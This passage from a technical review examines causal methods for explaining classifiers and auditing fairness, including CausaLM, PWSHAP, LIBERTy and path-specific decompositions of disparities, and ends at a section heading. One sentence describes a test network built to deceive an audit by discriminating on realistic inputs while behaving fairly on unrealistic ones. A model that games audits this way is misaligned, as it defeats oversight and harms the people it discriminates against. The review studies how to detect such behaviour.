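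They compared the true effect with two scores based on correlation. The first is the difference in average output between images with and without the concept. The second, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), finds a direction inside the network that separates images with the concept from other images. Its score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the output for that class.

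| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Simple comparison | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
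| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

Both scores are too high in every row, but the error does not grow steadily with the correlation. In another version of the bars, 90% of horizontal and 10% of vertical bars were red. The network still did not use colour, so the true effect was zero. With a classifier that makes no mistakes, the simple comparison would give 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, all of it error. At 99% and 1%, the comparison gives 1.00, but the network does use colour, so the error is only 0.42. The simple comparison is therefore most misleading when colour and orientation are strongly correlated in the data but the network does not use colour.

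TCAV measures a share of images, not a change in the output, so subtracting the true effect from a TCAV score does not give a meaningful error. Still, a score of 0.76 for a colour that the network ignores would mislead most readers.

How much a network relies on a correlated concept also depends on how hard the classes are to tell apart. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because classifiers easily confuse them. When the classes were easier to distinguish, the pasted object had no effect on the networks' output.

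The third dataset contained handwritten digits, and each digit tended to appear in its own colour. As the link between digit and colour weakened, the true effect of colour fell from 0.094 to 0.058, and the estimate from the simple comparison fell from 0.154 to 0.118. The simple comparison overstated the effect by about 0.06 throughout.

### Changing one concept with a generative model

Nobody can rerun the process that produced an ordinary photograph, so Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress and rebuild images. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers. The decoder generates an image from such a list, a class label and a concept label.

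In one method, the decoder drew two images from the same list of random numbers and class label, one with the concept and one without. In the other, the encoder summarized a real image, and the decoder redrew it with the concept label flipped. Both methods estimated the concept's effect as the average difference in the classifier's output between the paired images.

The decoder alone came within 0.07 of the true effect in all eight rows of the table. Redrawing real images was less accurate. It gave 0.30 instead of 0.58 for bars with 99% and 1% red, and 0.35 instead of 0.69 for rooms with the same percentages.

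The autoencoder learns from the same confounded images as the classifier, so it could draw cars when asked for bicycles. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. Changing the class label should have a large effect, and on the coloured digits it averaged 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. Changing a randomly assigned dummy label should have no effect, and it averaged 0.003. They say that passing these checks does not prove an estimate right. Neither check involves a confounded concept, where the autoencoder is most likely to fail.

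They also tested the method on photographs of celebrities, using a classifier that distinguishes men from women and training data in which blond hair was more common among women. The true effect of hair colour was unknown, so they used StarGAN, another generative model, as the reference. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blond, redrawing real photographs gave an estimated effect of 0.513 with the autoencoder and 0.523 with StarGAN, while the simple comparison gave 0.752. The agreement between the two models is limited evidence that the estimate is accurate, because both redrew real photographs, the procedure that gave estimates far too low for bars and rooms.

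### Making a language model forget a concept

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) changes the model's internal representation of a text rather than the text itself, because it was still very difficult to generate a realistic text that differed from another in only one concept. Its main example is a classifier that judges whether a news article is positive or negative. The judgement may depend on the writer's adjectives, but it may also depend on the politician in the article, who influences which adjectives the writer uses.

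The method starts with BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers for a classifier to use. The analyst trains a copy of BERT further to minimize

loss = language loss + loss on the control concept − λ × loss on the treated concept

The language loss comes from BERT's original training tasks, such as filling in missing words. The control term rewards the copy for keeping information about a named confounder, here the politician. The last term rewards it for making the treated concept, here adjectives, impossible to detect. Two classifiers, one trained on this copy and one on the original BERT, then classify the same texts. The estimated effect is the absolute difference between their class probabilities, summed over the classes and averaged over the texts.

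What the copy should keep depends on the causal graph. If the politician influences the adjectives, the politician is a confounder when we study the adjectives, so the copy should keep the politician. If we study the politician in the same graph, the adjectives are a mediator, and keeping them gives us only the politician's direct effect.

Feder and colleagues compared their estimates with known counterfactuals. They created these by deleting the adjectives from product and film reviews. For gender and race, they used templates to write 33,738 sentences, each expressing a mood, and switched the names and pronouns. They also varied how strongly each concept was linked to the class in the data. The table includes iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes a concept from the representation without protecting any other.

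| Concept | Link with the class | Known effect | CausaLM | Simple comparison | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | little or none | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | not tested |
| Adjectives | moderate | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | not tested |
| Adjectives | strong | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | not tested |
| Gender | little or none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | moderate | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
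| Gender | strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | little or none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | moderate | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were always within 0.04 of the known effect. An error of that size is small for adjectives but large for race in the first version, where the estimate is three times the known effect. The predictions of two separately trained classifiers will always differ a little, and absolute differences cannot cancel out, so the method probably tends to overestimate very small effects.

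The simple comparison was too low in seven of the nine text experiments, whereas it was always too high for images. It was too low partly because the known effect takes the absolute change for each text and then averages, while the simple comparison averages first, so changes in opposite directions cancel. The low values are therefore not evidence that confounding hid the effects.

INLP greatly overestimated the effects. Feder and colleagues suggest that it removes information about other concepts as well as the target concept. When race was unrelated to mood, INLP estimated the effect of race as 0.591, although the known effect was 0.014, so it may also have damaged the representation more generally.

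For gender and race, the known effect and the estimate are also slightly different quantities. The known effect comes from switching a name, which moves a person from one group to the other, while the estimate comes from forgetting, which removes the information. Without that information, a classifier might give an answer halfway between its answers for the two groups, which would make the estimate half as large as the known effect. Some of the close agreement in the table may therefore come from errors that offset each other.

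### Confounders that nobody recorded

CausaLM can protect only labelled concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) address unlabelled confounders in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*. They work with concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts from an image and then predict the class from those concepts. The predicted concepts serve as the explanation.

In a bird photograph, for example, green light reflected from water changes the pixels and may also lead an annotator to record that the bird has a green back. A model trained on such records learns to read "green back" from the lighting. Bahadori and Heckerman describe the record as a sum:

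recorded concept = part due to the species + individual variation + part due to the confounder

They assume that the confounder is independent of the species. The average of the last two parts is then the same for every species, so averaging the records within each species leaves the part due to the species plus a constant. This is a version of two-stage regression with an instrumental variable, in which the label is the instrument:

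1. The analyst predicts each concept from the label, which for birds means taking the species average.
2. A network learns to predict these averages from the images, in place of the original records.
3. Another network learns to predict the label from the predicted concepts.

Bahadori and Heckerman's causal graph also has an arrow from the label directly to the image, which represents visible differences that the recorded concepts don't cover, so the label is not a standard instrumental variable. Their procedure attributes as much as possible to the concepts before it accounts for this direct path, so it may attribute some of those differences to the concepts.

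The test of the method used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with 312 concepts. For 112 of the concepts, the image predicted the annotation better than the species did, which could indicate confounding or noise. The ten concepts with the largest gaps all concerned colour. In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, the annotator had recorded a green back with full certainty (1.0), but the species average was 0.12 and the new method predicted 0.11. The correct species was among the model's top five predictions 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5%.

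The better accuracy is not strong evidence that the method removed confounding. The species averages are computed from the label, so a network trained to predict them is learning to recognize the species. Averaging also erases real differences within a species, such as those between males and females.

The independence assumption is often doubtful. People photograph gulls over water and woodpeckers on trees, so the background depends on the species. In the bar dataset, where 99% of the bars in one class and 1% in the other are red, the class averages for "red" would be 0.99 and 0.01. Replacing each bar's colour with its class average would make colour a perfect indicator of the class, which would strengthen the bias rather than remove it.

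Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser take another approach in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. They leave the classifier alone and look for a causal graph of its output and the recorded concepts that allows for unrecorded common causes. They use FCI (fast causal inference), an algorithm that tests which variables are independent, both overall and among cases alike in other variables. It then draws one of three kinds of edge between a concept and the output:

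- an arrow to the output, if the concept affects it directly or through other concepts
- a two-headed arrow, if they share a hidden cause and the concept does not affect the output
- an arrow with a circle at its start, if the concept may affect the output but hidden confounding is also possible

Sani and colleagues demonstrated this with images of shapes. The classifier's output depended only on whether an image contained a vertical or a horizontal bar. Horizontal bars made triangles more likely. Circles did too, but they were unrelated to the bars. The researchers then left horizontal bars out of the records, which made them a hidden common cause of the triangles and the output.

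A simple comparison would wrongly attribute an effect on the output to triangles. FCI avoided this mistake because circles were related to triangles but not to the output, and became related to the output once triangles were held fixed. This pattern means that triangles are a collider between circles and whatever links triangles to the output, so triangles cannot be a cause of the output. FCI drew a two-headed arrow between triangles and the output, and marked vertical bars as a possible cause. Without a variable like the circle, FCI could not have ruled out an effect of triangles.

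Shapley values that adjust for recorded concepts can fail when a concept is missing from the records. Sani and colleagues give an example in which the output includes the product μ₀Z₁Z₃. For an image in which Z₁ has its average value, the adjusted Shapley value of Z₁ is −½ μ₀ × Cov(Z₁, Z₃). If the records lack Z₃, the calculation gives zero instead.

The results are harder to judge on real images. For a network that sorts birds into nine groups, FCI most often marked wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes, while wing colour came out as unimportant. The photographs come from the collection that Bahadori and Heckerman used. Several of its colour records were unreliable, and errors in a record can make a concept look less important than it is.

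For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the most stable candidate causes of the output were infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because these conditions are clinically relevant. However, they used 120 images with pneumonia and 120 whose reports listed no findings, so none of the control images had any of the seven conditions they examined. Any condition common among the pneumonia images would therefore be associated with the output of a reasonably accurate network, whichever features the network used. The frequencies they report also combine definite causes with possible ones.

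### Texts written from a known causal graph

These methods predate current language models, which can easily rewrite a text to make a counterfactual but may not change the right things. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark to test this. An earlier benchmark, CEBaB, covered four concepts in restaurant reviews, which people edited to create the counterfactuals. LIBERTy has three sets of texts: interviews with nurses about violence at work, forum posts describing symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. Each set has a causal graph with at least eight concepts, including confounders and mediators.

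A program computes each concept's value from equations and noise terms. GPT-4o then writes a text that expresses those values, following a template and the details of an invented author. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, keeps all the noise terms, and recomputes the concepts that depend on it. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same template and author.

For the applicant with C = 1, X = 2 and M = 3 in the three-input example, changing X to 0 while keeping M's own part of 1.4 lowers M to 0.6 + 1.4 = 2. If the classifier again measures these qualities perfectly, its output falls from 11 to 7, whereas changing X alone would lower it only to 9. Toker and colleagues also call their measure the causal concept effect, but it is a total effect, which includes the change through M, while the one Goyal and colleagues defined in 2019 is direct.

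Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three on the benchmark's texts and used the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, without further training. The table shows each explanation method's error, where 0 is perfect. The order score is how often the method correctly ranks two changes by the size of their effect on a class probability, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Explanation method | Average error | Average order score | Error for DeBERTa (trained on the texts) | Error for GPT-4o |
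|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, using an encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Exact matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
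| Linear erasure of the concept (symptom posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | not tested |

Matching finds an existing text that has the new value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original, then compares the model's outputs for the two. The best version did very well for DeBERTa but was only slightly ahead of the others for GPT-4o. That version's encoder was trained on the same task and the same kind of texts as DeBERTa, so the two probably treated much the same texts as similar.

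Counterfactuals written by a language model had beaten matching on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy they ordered the effects no better than guessing. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models edit text in similar ways, so methods could score well on CEBaB by imitating human edits. The best prompt on LIBERTy included instructions to keep the confounders fixed and let the mediators change. But the language model also needs information about how far each mediator should change. It had no way of learning the equations invented for the benchmark, while the matching methods used texts generated from those equations. In a real application, a language model might have more information about how the concepts are related, so LIBERTy may understate how useful counterfactuals written by a language model would be.

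The main results average over all the concepts, so they don't show whether explanations are worse for confounded concepts or for those that act through mediators. In the job applications, gender shows how the models respond to a mediated effect, because it affects an applicant's true rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. On a scale from 0 to 2, its true effect was 0.369. The three trained models' responses were close to this, at 0.361 to 0.432, but a model could reach the right total by responding directly to words that reveal gender and giving too little weight to education. Measuring the direct response separately would require texts in which gender changes and the mediators stay fixed.

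Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o responded less, by 0.283 and 0.208. Toker and colleagues say that safety training makes the models respond weakly to demographic concepts. Another likely reason is that neither model had been given information on how the benchmark's ratings depend on education and experience. GPT-4o also wrote the texts it judged, and it dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how models of late 2026 would respond.

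LIBERTy contains only text. *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read text and images together, using medical cases in which a misleading sentence overrides the evidence in a scan, such as a note of "no cough reported" beside an X-ray that shows pneumonia. Suppressing a small set of attention heads, which pass information between parts of the input, reduced how often the models followed the misleading text by up to 41 percentage points. This shows where in the network the conflict is decided, but it doesn't measure the effects of individual concepts.

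## A protected attribute: direct, mediated and confounded effects on a decision

Many countries forbid discrimination by features such as sex and race, which lawyers call protected attributes. When decisions differ between men and women, people often judge the difference by how it arose. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of female applicants than male applicants to graduate study, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. *Counterfactual fairness* (2020) uses this case to show why analysts need to separate the direct effect of sex from its effect through other features, here the choice of department.

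### An admissions gap of 0.22

Suppose a network predicts an applicant's chance of admission from sex and chosen department. For a man, it predicts 0.7 in department A and 0.3 in department B. For a woman, it subtracts 0.02 in either department. Of the men, 70% choose A, compared with 20% of the women. The average predictions are

men: 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58

women: 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.36

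The gap between men's and women's average predictions is 0.22. If the women kept their departments but their sex input were changed to male, their average would be 0.38, so 0.02 of the gap is direct. The other 0.20 is mediated by department, because the shares of men and women choosing department A differ by 50 percentage points and the two departments' predictions differ by 0.4. An engineer can remove the direct part by changing how the network uses sex, but the mediated part would remain.

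A single applicant's attribution differs from these figures. Suppose half the applicants are women. For a woman who applied to B, the causal Shapley value of sex is −0.06, of which −0.01 is direct and −0.05 is mediated. These values are smaller than the effects because the method compares her with the average of all applicants, half of whom are women, and because department enters before sex in one of the two orders.

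### PWSHAP: the paths of one attribute

Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues (2023), in *PWSHAP*, designed a method to explain the effect of one yes-or-no feature, such as sex. The analyst supplies a trained network and a causal graph. For any set S of the other features, the method compares the average predictions for women and men who share the applicant's values of those features:

effect(S) = E[ f | x_S, woman ] − E[ f | x_S, man ]

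The path-wise effect of a feature D is then

effect(all other features) − effect(all other features except D)

In the admissions example, department is the only other feature. Women's predictions are 0.02 lower than men's within each department and 0.22 lower overall, so the path-wise effect of department is −0.02 − (−0.22) = 0.20.

The size is right, but the sign is the opposite of the usual one. Choice of department lowers women's average prediction, but a reader could take 0.20 to mean that it helps them. The formula measures how much the apparent effect of sex changes once we specify the department. The same reversal occurs in Ter-Minassian and colleagues' own admissions example. If the penalty for women differs between departments, the path-wise effect also includes the difference between the penalty in this applicant's department and the average penalty across women's departments.

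The method obtains effect(S) from the conditional Shapley value of sex. For a woman, each term of that value is effect(S) multiplied by a weight, 1 minus the share of women among people with the same x_S. With no other features specified, the term is 0.5 × (−0.22) = −0.11. Dividing by the weight recovers the effect. If the other features almost reveal a person's sex, the weight can be close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small errors.

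Computing the numbers requires assuming that both sexes occur in every combination of the other features. Interpreting them causally also requires that sex affects the outcome and that the independences implied by the graph hold in the data. For mediated effects, no unrecorded variable may confound the relationships among sex, department and the outcome, and sex must not affect any confounder of department and outcome. Ter-Minassian and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually consider the last condition unrealistic. They argue that sex and race are often naturally randomized. This would rule out common causes of the attribute and the outcome, but not common causes of department and admission, such as exam results.

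An exam result that also affects choice of department causes a problem even when it is recorded. Department is then a collider of sex and exam result, so comparing men and women in the same department creates an association between sex and exam result. In one of the supplement's examples, the exam result gets a path-wise effect of about 3% of its weight in the model, although sex does not affect exam results. Ter-Minassian and colleagues give an alternative definition that avoids this error, but it would not work for their other uses of the method, and they leave the choice between the definitions open.

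### What the PWSHAP experiments found

Ter-Minassian and colleagues simulated admissions data in which sex affected neither department nor exam results, only department, or both. The table shows the absolute value of each average effect, in standard deviations of the outcome, over 25 data sets of 200 applicants each.

| What sex affects | Path-wise effect, exam result | Path-wise effect, department | Mediated part of causal Shapley value |
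|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Department only | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

PWSHAP correctly identified which features were mediators, whereas the mediated part of the causal Shapley value combines their effects into one number. In a similar simulation, PWSHAP distinguished confounders from other features. The table uses absolute values, so it can't show the reversed sign.

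Another test used a network built to deceive an audit by discriminating on realistic inputs and behaving fairly on unrealistic ones. Marginal Shapley values use both kinds of input, so they made this network look fairer than it was. Conditional Shapley values and PWSHAP gave almost the same results for it as for an openly unfair network. However, the path-wise effects for the openly unfair network did not match the theoretical values. Ter-Minassian and colleagues think the likely causes were poor estimates of the conditional distributions and division by small weights.

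Ter-Minassian and colleagues also explained a random forest's prediction for one person in US census data, a divorced white manager aged 38. The model gave this person a 0.53 probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. The average difference between white and non-white people was −0.005 with no other feature specified. The path-wise effect of marital status was 0.361, which they interpret as the predominant mediated effect of race. But 0.361 is how much specifying marital status raised the estimated effect of being white. If race and marital status did not interact in the model, this increase would mean that being white lowered the prediction through marital status.

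The estimate is also doubtful. The researchers coded marital status as a number and filled in missing values by linear regression, which can produce values between two categories. They report a standard deviation of only 0.004, but it comes from ten overlapping subsamples of the same 5,000 people. In a second analysis, on occupation, three estimates between 0.15 and 0.22 had standard deviations between 0.8 and 2.0.

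### Dividing an observed disparity

PWSHAP starts from one person's prediction, but an auditor more often wants to explain a difference between two groups. Zhang and Bareinboim showed in 2018 how to divide such a difference into direct, mediated and spurious parts, where the spurious part is due to confounders. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that Plečko and Bareinboim later built a broader analysis of fairness on the same three effects.

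Write x₀ for the reference group, x₁ for the other group and W for the mediators. The parts are

direct = E[ Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀ ] − E[ Y(x₀, W(x₀)) | x₀ ]

mediated = E[ Y(x₁, W(x₁)) | x₀ ] − E[ Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀ ]

spurious = E[ Y(x₁, W(x₁)) | x₁ ] − E[ Y(x₁, W(x₁)) | x₀ ]

The first two parts describe people in the reference group. We change their attribute along the direct route, and then along the mediated route as well. The third part compares the two groups after giving everyone the same attribute, so any remaining difference must come from elsewhere. The three parts add up exactly to E[Y | x₁] − E[Y | x₀], because the intermediate terms cancel. Any interaction between the attribute and the mediators counts as mediated. (Many papers define the last two parts with the opposite sign and subtract them.)

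In the admissions example, suppose the network also adds 0.10 for applicants over 25, and that 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants are over 25. The gap rises to 0.25, of which 0.02 is direct, 0.20 mediated and 0.03 spurious. An applicant's sex and age have no obvious common cause, so the association more likely comes from differences in who applies. The three-part division counts the 0.03 as spurious under either explanation.

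According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), the direct part is zero if the graph has no arrow from the attribute to the outcome, the mediated part is zero if there is no path through other variables, and the spurious part is zero if there is no backdoor path.

Separating the effects is useful even when there is no visible gap, because opposite effects can cancel. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a small hiring example in which the direct effect on women is −1/6, the mediated effect is 0 and the spurious effect is +1/6. Without interactions, the employer would hire equal shares of women and men despite discriminating directly against women.

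### Replacing the world's mechanisms with a language model's

A network that scores applicants receives their departments from the records. A language model that writes a story about an applicant may also have to invent the department, so it can introduce a disparity at more than one point. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extends the three-part division to find where this happens. The calculation uses averages of the form

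Σ over z, w of P(y | x_y, z, w) × P(w | x_w, z) × P(z | x_z)

where z stands for the confounders and w for the mediators. The three values x_y, x_w and x_z set the attribute separately for the direct, mediated and spurious routes. Each of the three probabilities can come from either survey data or the language model. Plečko replaces them one at a time, first the outcome, then the mediators, then the attribute and confounders, and recalculates the effects after each step.

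The real data came from three US surveys from 2023, with 8,192 people sampled from each. The analyses of the two health surveys compared African-American or Hispanic people with white people. The confounders were age and sex, and the mediators included education and income. In the diabetes analysis, body mass index and exercise were also mediators. The analysis of the income survey compared employed women and men, with age, race and region as confounders and education, working hours and type of employer as mediators. The table gives the effects in percentage points with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean a worse outcome for minorities or women.

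| Outcome | Direct | Mediated | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Income below $50,000 | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

Plečko tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek, Ministral and Phi families. For each person, Plečko gave the model some of the facts and asked for a short story that included the missing ones. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the ten, then extracted the answers from the stories. In a check of 140 answers, 4.9% of the stories were inconclusive, and its answers matched a human reader's on 96.4% of the rest.

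The main case study concerns Gemma 3 27B and marijuana use.

| Source of the data | Direct | Mediated | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from the survey | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Marijuana use from Gemma | −1.8 ± 2.7 | −1.1 ± 1.2 | about 3.7 |
| Education, income and marijuana use from Gemma | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | 6.7 ± 3.2 |
| Everything from Gemma | −1.0 ± 8.3 | 1.0 ± 4.9 | 5.8 ± 8.9 |

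In the survey, minority respondents were less likely to use marijuana than white respondents of the same age, sex, education and income, which is a negative direct effect. When Gemma generated the values for education, income and marijuana use, the direct effect became positive. Plečko concludes that the model encodes a stereotype of minorities as heavier users.

That conclusion holds for only one of the three steps. When Gemma received each person's real education and income, the direct effect was still negative and not clearly different from the survey's. When Gemma generated everything, the interval was so wide that it included both the survey's −3.8 and the stereotyped 4.3. The result is therefore relevant when someone gives Gemma a person's race, sex and age and lets it fill in the rest, but it is weak evidence about a risk score that uses a complete record.

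The number of comparisons also weakens the evidence from the 4.3 ± 2.9 estimate. Ten models, three surveys and nine effects for each combination give 270 estimates. If every true effect were zero, we would expect about one of these estimates to be at least that far from zero relative to its uncertainty. The evidence for a departure from the survey is stronger. If we treat the two estimates as independent, they differ by about 8 ± 3.4 points.

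For diabetes, Qwen 3.5 27B reversed the direct effect (−1.8 ± 1.6) and the mediated effect (−6.3 ± 1.5) even when it generated all the data. When it replaced only the outcome, the direct effect was already close to zero, but the mediated effect was still 3.2. The mediated effect therefore reversed because of the people Qwen invented, not because of how it predicted diabetes for real people.

For every model and survey, Plečko classified each of the model's effects by how it compared with the survey's. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the effects were larger than in the survey, 30% to 59% were smaller, and 7% to 44% had the opposite sign. The classification ignores uncertainty, and three of the nine survey effects are indistinguishable from zero, so an opposite sign on one of those three means little. The percentages are all multiples of 1/27, which fits the full set of 27 effects per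 model, although Plečko describes them as covering only effects that disadvantage the protected group. Models from the same family were no more alike than models from different families.

A model that matches the survey is accurate but not necessarily fair. A model that reproduced women's direct disadvantage of 10.4 points in income would match the survey, but an employer who used it to set salaries would perpetuate the gap. For diabetes, a model that failed to reproduce the higher risk among minorities could lead a clinic to miss patients who need testing.

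### Whether anyone can intervene on race

The notation do(X = x) assumes that someone could set X and leave all the other equations unchanged. Nobody can assign a person a race, and race affects so much of life from birth that it is unclear what the same person with another race would be like. A stronger objection is that living in certain neighbourhoods, or receiving certain treatment from the police, is part of what it means to belong to a race in a particular society. Race would then have no effect separate from these supposed mediators, so its effect could not be divided into direct and mediated routes.

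For the direct effect on a network's output, the simple reply is that the auditor can change the entry for sex or race and run the network again. In the admissions example, this changes the prediction by 0.02, whatever we think about the nature of sex. The reply doesn't cover the mediated effect, which depends on how real applicants choose departments.

Another reply is to study a mechanism that people could change. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to overestimate it in patients with dark skin. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, ask how ventilation decisions for Black patients would change if their oxygen measurements were as they would be for white patients and everything else stayed the same. In two large sets of hospital records, they found little effect on how often patients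 received invasive ventilation. The effect on its duration was larger and differed between the two sets. A manufacturer can build a better oximeter, so this question does not require imagining a patient with a different race. However, the researchers' mediator also includes the patient's true oxygen level, so their estimate covers more than the device's error.

A sceptic can also accept the numbers without interpreting them causally. Under the assumptions of the graph, the three parts reduce to averages that an analyst can calculate from records. The mediated 0.20 then means only that the gap would be 0.20 smaller in a population where men and women chose departments in the same proportions and the predictions stayed the same. This describes a disparity, but a university can't use it to predict what would happen if it changed how women choose departments.

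### Who decides which routes are acceptable

Ter-Minassian and colleagues treat the direct route as unfair and the route through department as fair, because applicants choose where to apply. *Counterfactual fairness* also treats only the direct effect as unfair. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that other routes could be judged unfair too. The admissions network is unfair by 0.02 if only the direct effect counts, or by 0.22 if the total effect does.

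The mediated part may also be unfair, because applicants' choices of department have causes. Women may avoid department A because its staff discourage them. The university also decides how many places each department has, which partly explains why B rejects so many applicants. An analyst with data on discouragement could divide the 0.20 further, but no calculation can determine whether it is fair to give B fewer places. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* notes that a single figure for the mediated part combines acceptable and unacceptable routes, so it doesn't help answer that question either.

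Defenders of the causal approach don't claim that it settles such questions. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* argues that causal language makes the value judgments more explicit. It also suggests using the graph to find interventions that could be made before the decision. In this example, the university could add places in B, which would reduce a gap that correcting the network's use of sex cannot. These are good reasons to separate the routes, but they leave open who should judge them. The people who build a network have no special authority to decide that applicants' choices are free.

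### One disparity under several graphs

The choice of graph can also determine whether a disparity counts as an effect of the attribute. Suppose a lender's network uses parental wealth, which differs by race. If race and parental wealth have common historical causes in the graph, the resulting disparity is spurious, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* explains that causal definitions of fairness permit spurious disparities. If the graph instead shows the family's race affecting the parents' wealth, the same disparity is mediated and open to objection. Ter-Minassian and colleagues assume that race is naturally randomized, which rules out a spurious part, whereas Plečko attributes −5.2 points of the diabetes disparity to confounders.

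The PWSHAP paper argues that PWSHAP values depend only on which features are related, and that the direction of the arrows matters only for interpretation. The path-wise effect of department is indeed 0.20 whether department is a mediator or a confounder, while the mediated part of the causal Shapley value would drop to zero if the analyst mistook department for a confounder. But a university that wants to know whether sex influences admissions needs the interpretation, which still depends on the graph.

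Missing mediators have a similar effect. In Plečko's analysis, the direct effect of race on diabetes includes every route that doesn't pass through education, income, body mass index or exercise, such as access to medical care. Recording access to care would move its contribution from the direct effect to the mediated effect. A direct effect in survey data is therefore not the same as discrimination by a decision-maker.

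Dividing an effect more finely requires stronger assumptions. *Fair Enough?* warns that the finer the effects an analyst wants, the less likely observational data alone are to determine them. Zhang and colleagues can identify their oximeter effect only if the oxygen measurements and the other mediators are causally linked in particular ways. Instead, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), which divides the effect of race on a score for predicting reoffending, looks for a range of values compatible with the data.

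*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal graphs by arguing that they make assumptions explicit and that ideas of fairness can mislead when they conflict with the real causal relationships. This is a sound reply to anyone who would use the raw gap of 0.22 instead, because treating the whole gap as the network's penalty on women is also a causal assumption. But the argument doesn't show that a particular graph is correct, so when experts disagree about an arrow, an auditor can calculate the three parts under each of their graphs and report how much the results differ.

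## Choosing what to adjust for: omitted confounders and colliders

The backdoor criterion depends on the arrows in a causal graph, so experts who disagree about an arrow often disagree about what to adjust for. Training a network adjusts each input for all the others without using the graph. This adjustment can remove bias, leave it in place or create it.

### A confounder missing from the records

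In the earlier example where income follows X + 2M + 3C plus independent noise and the records don't include C, a linear network trained on X and M gives them weights of 1.73 and 3.71. The weights are too high because the network also uses X and M to guess C. The best linear guess is 0.242X + 0.569M, so the best prediction of income is

X + 2M + 3 × (0.242X + 0.569M) = 1.73X + 3.71M

For a person with education X = 2 and job level M = 3, the network outputs 14.6. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients both attribute 3.5 of this to X and 11.1 to M. These attributions describe the network accurately, but the direct effects of education and job level on this person's income are only 2 and 6.

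Better training would not help, because a network that predicts well will have the confounded weights. Their mean squared error is 2.1 plus the noise variance in income, compared with 9 plus the noise variance for weights of 1 and 2.

The analyst can't repair this by choosing differently among the inputs that remain.

| Variables adjusted for | Slope of income on X | Slope of income on M |
|---|---|---|
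| None | 5.36 | 4.97 |
| The other recorded input | 1.73 | 3.71 |
| The other recorded input and C | 1 | 2 |

The slope of 1.73 is close to X's total effect of 2 only because two errors nearly cancel. Holding M fixed removes the mediated effect of 1, and leaving out C adds 0.73. If M's coefficient in the income formula were 5, X's total effect would be 3.5, but its slope would still be 1.73. If an analyst draws C in the graph as a hidden common cause, the identification checks for do-Shapley values will at least show that the records can't determine these effects.

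### When adjustment creates the bias

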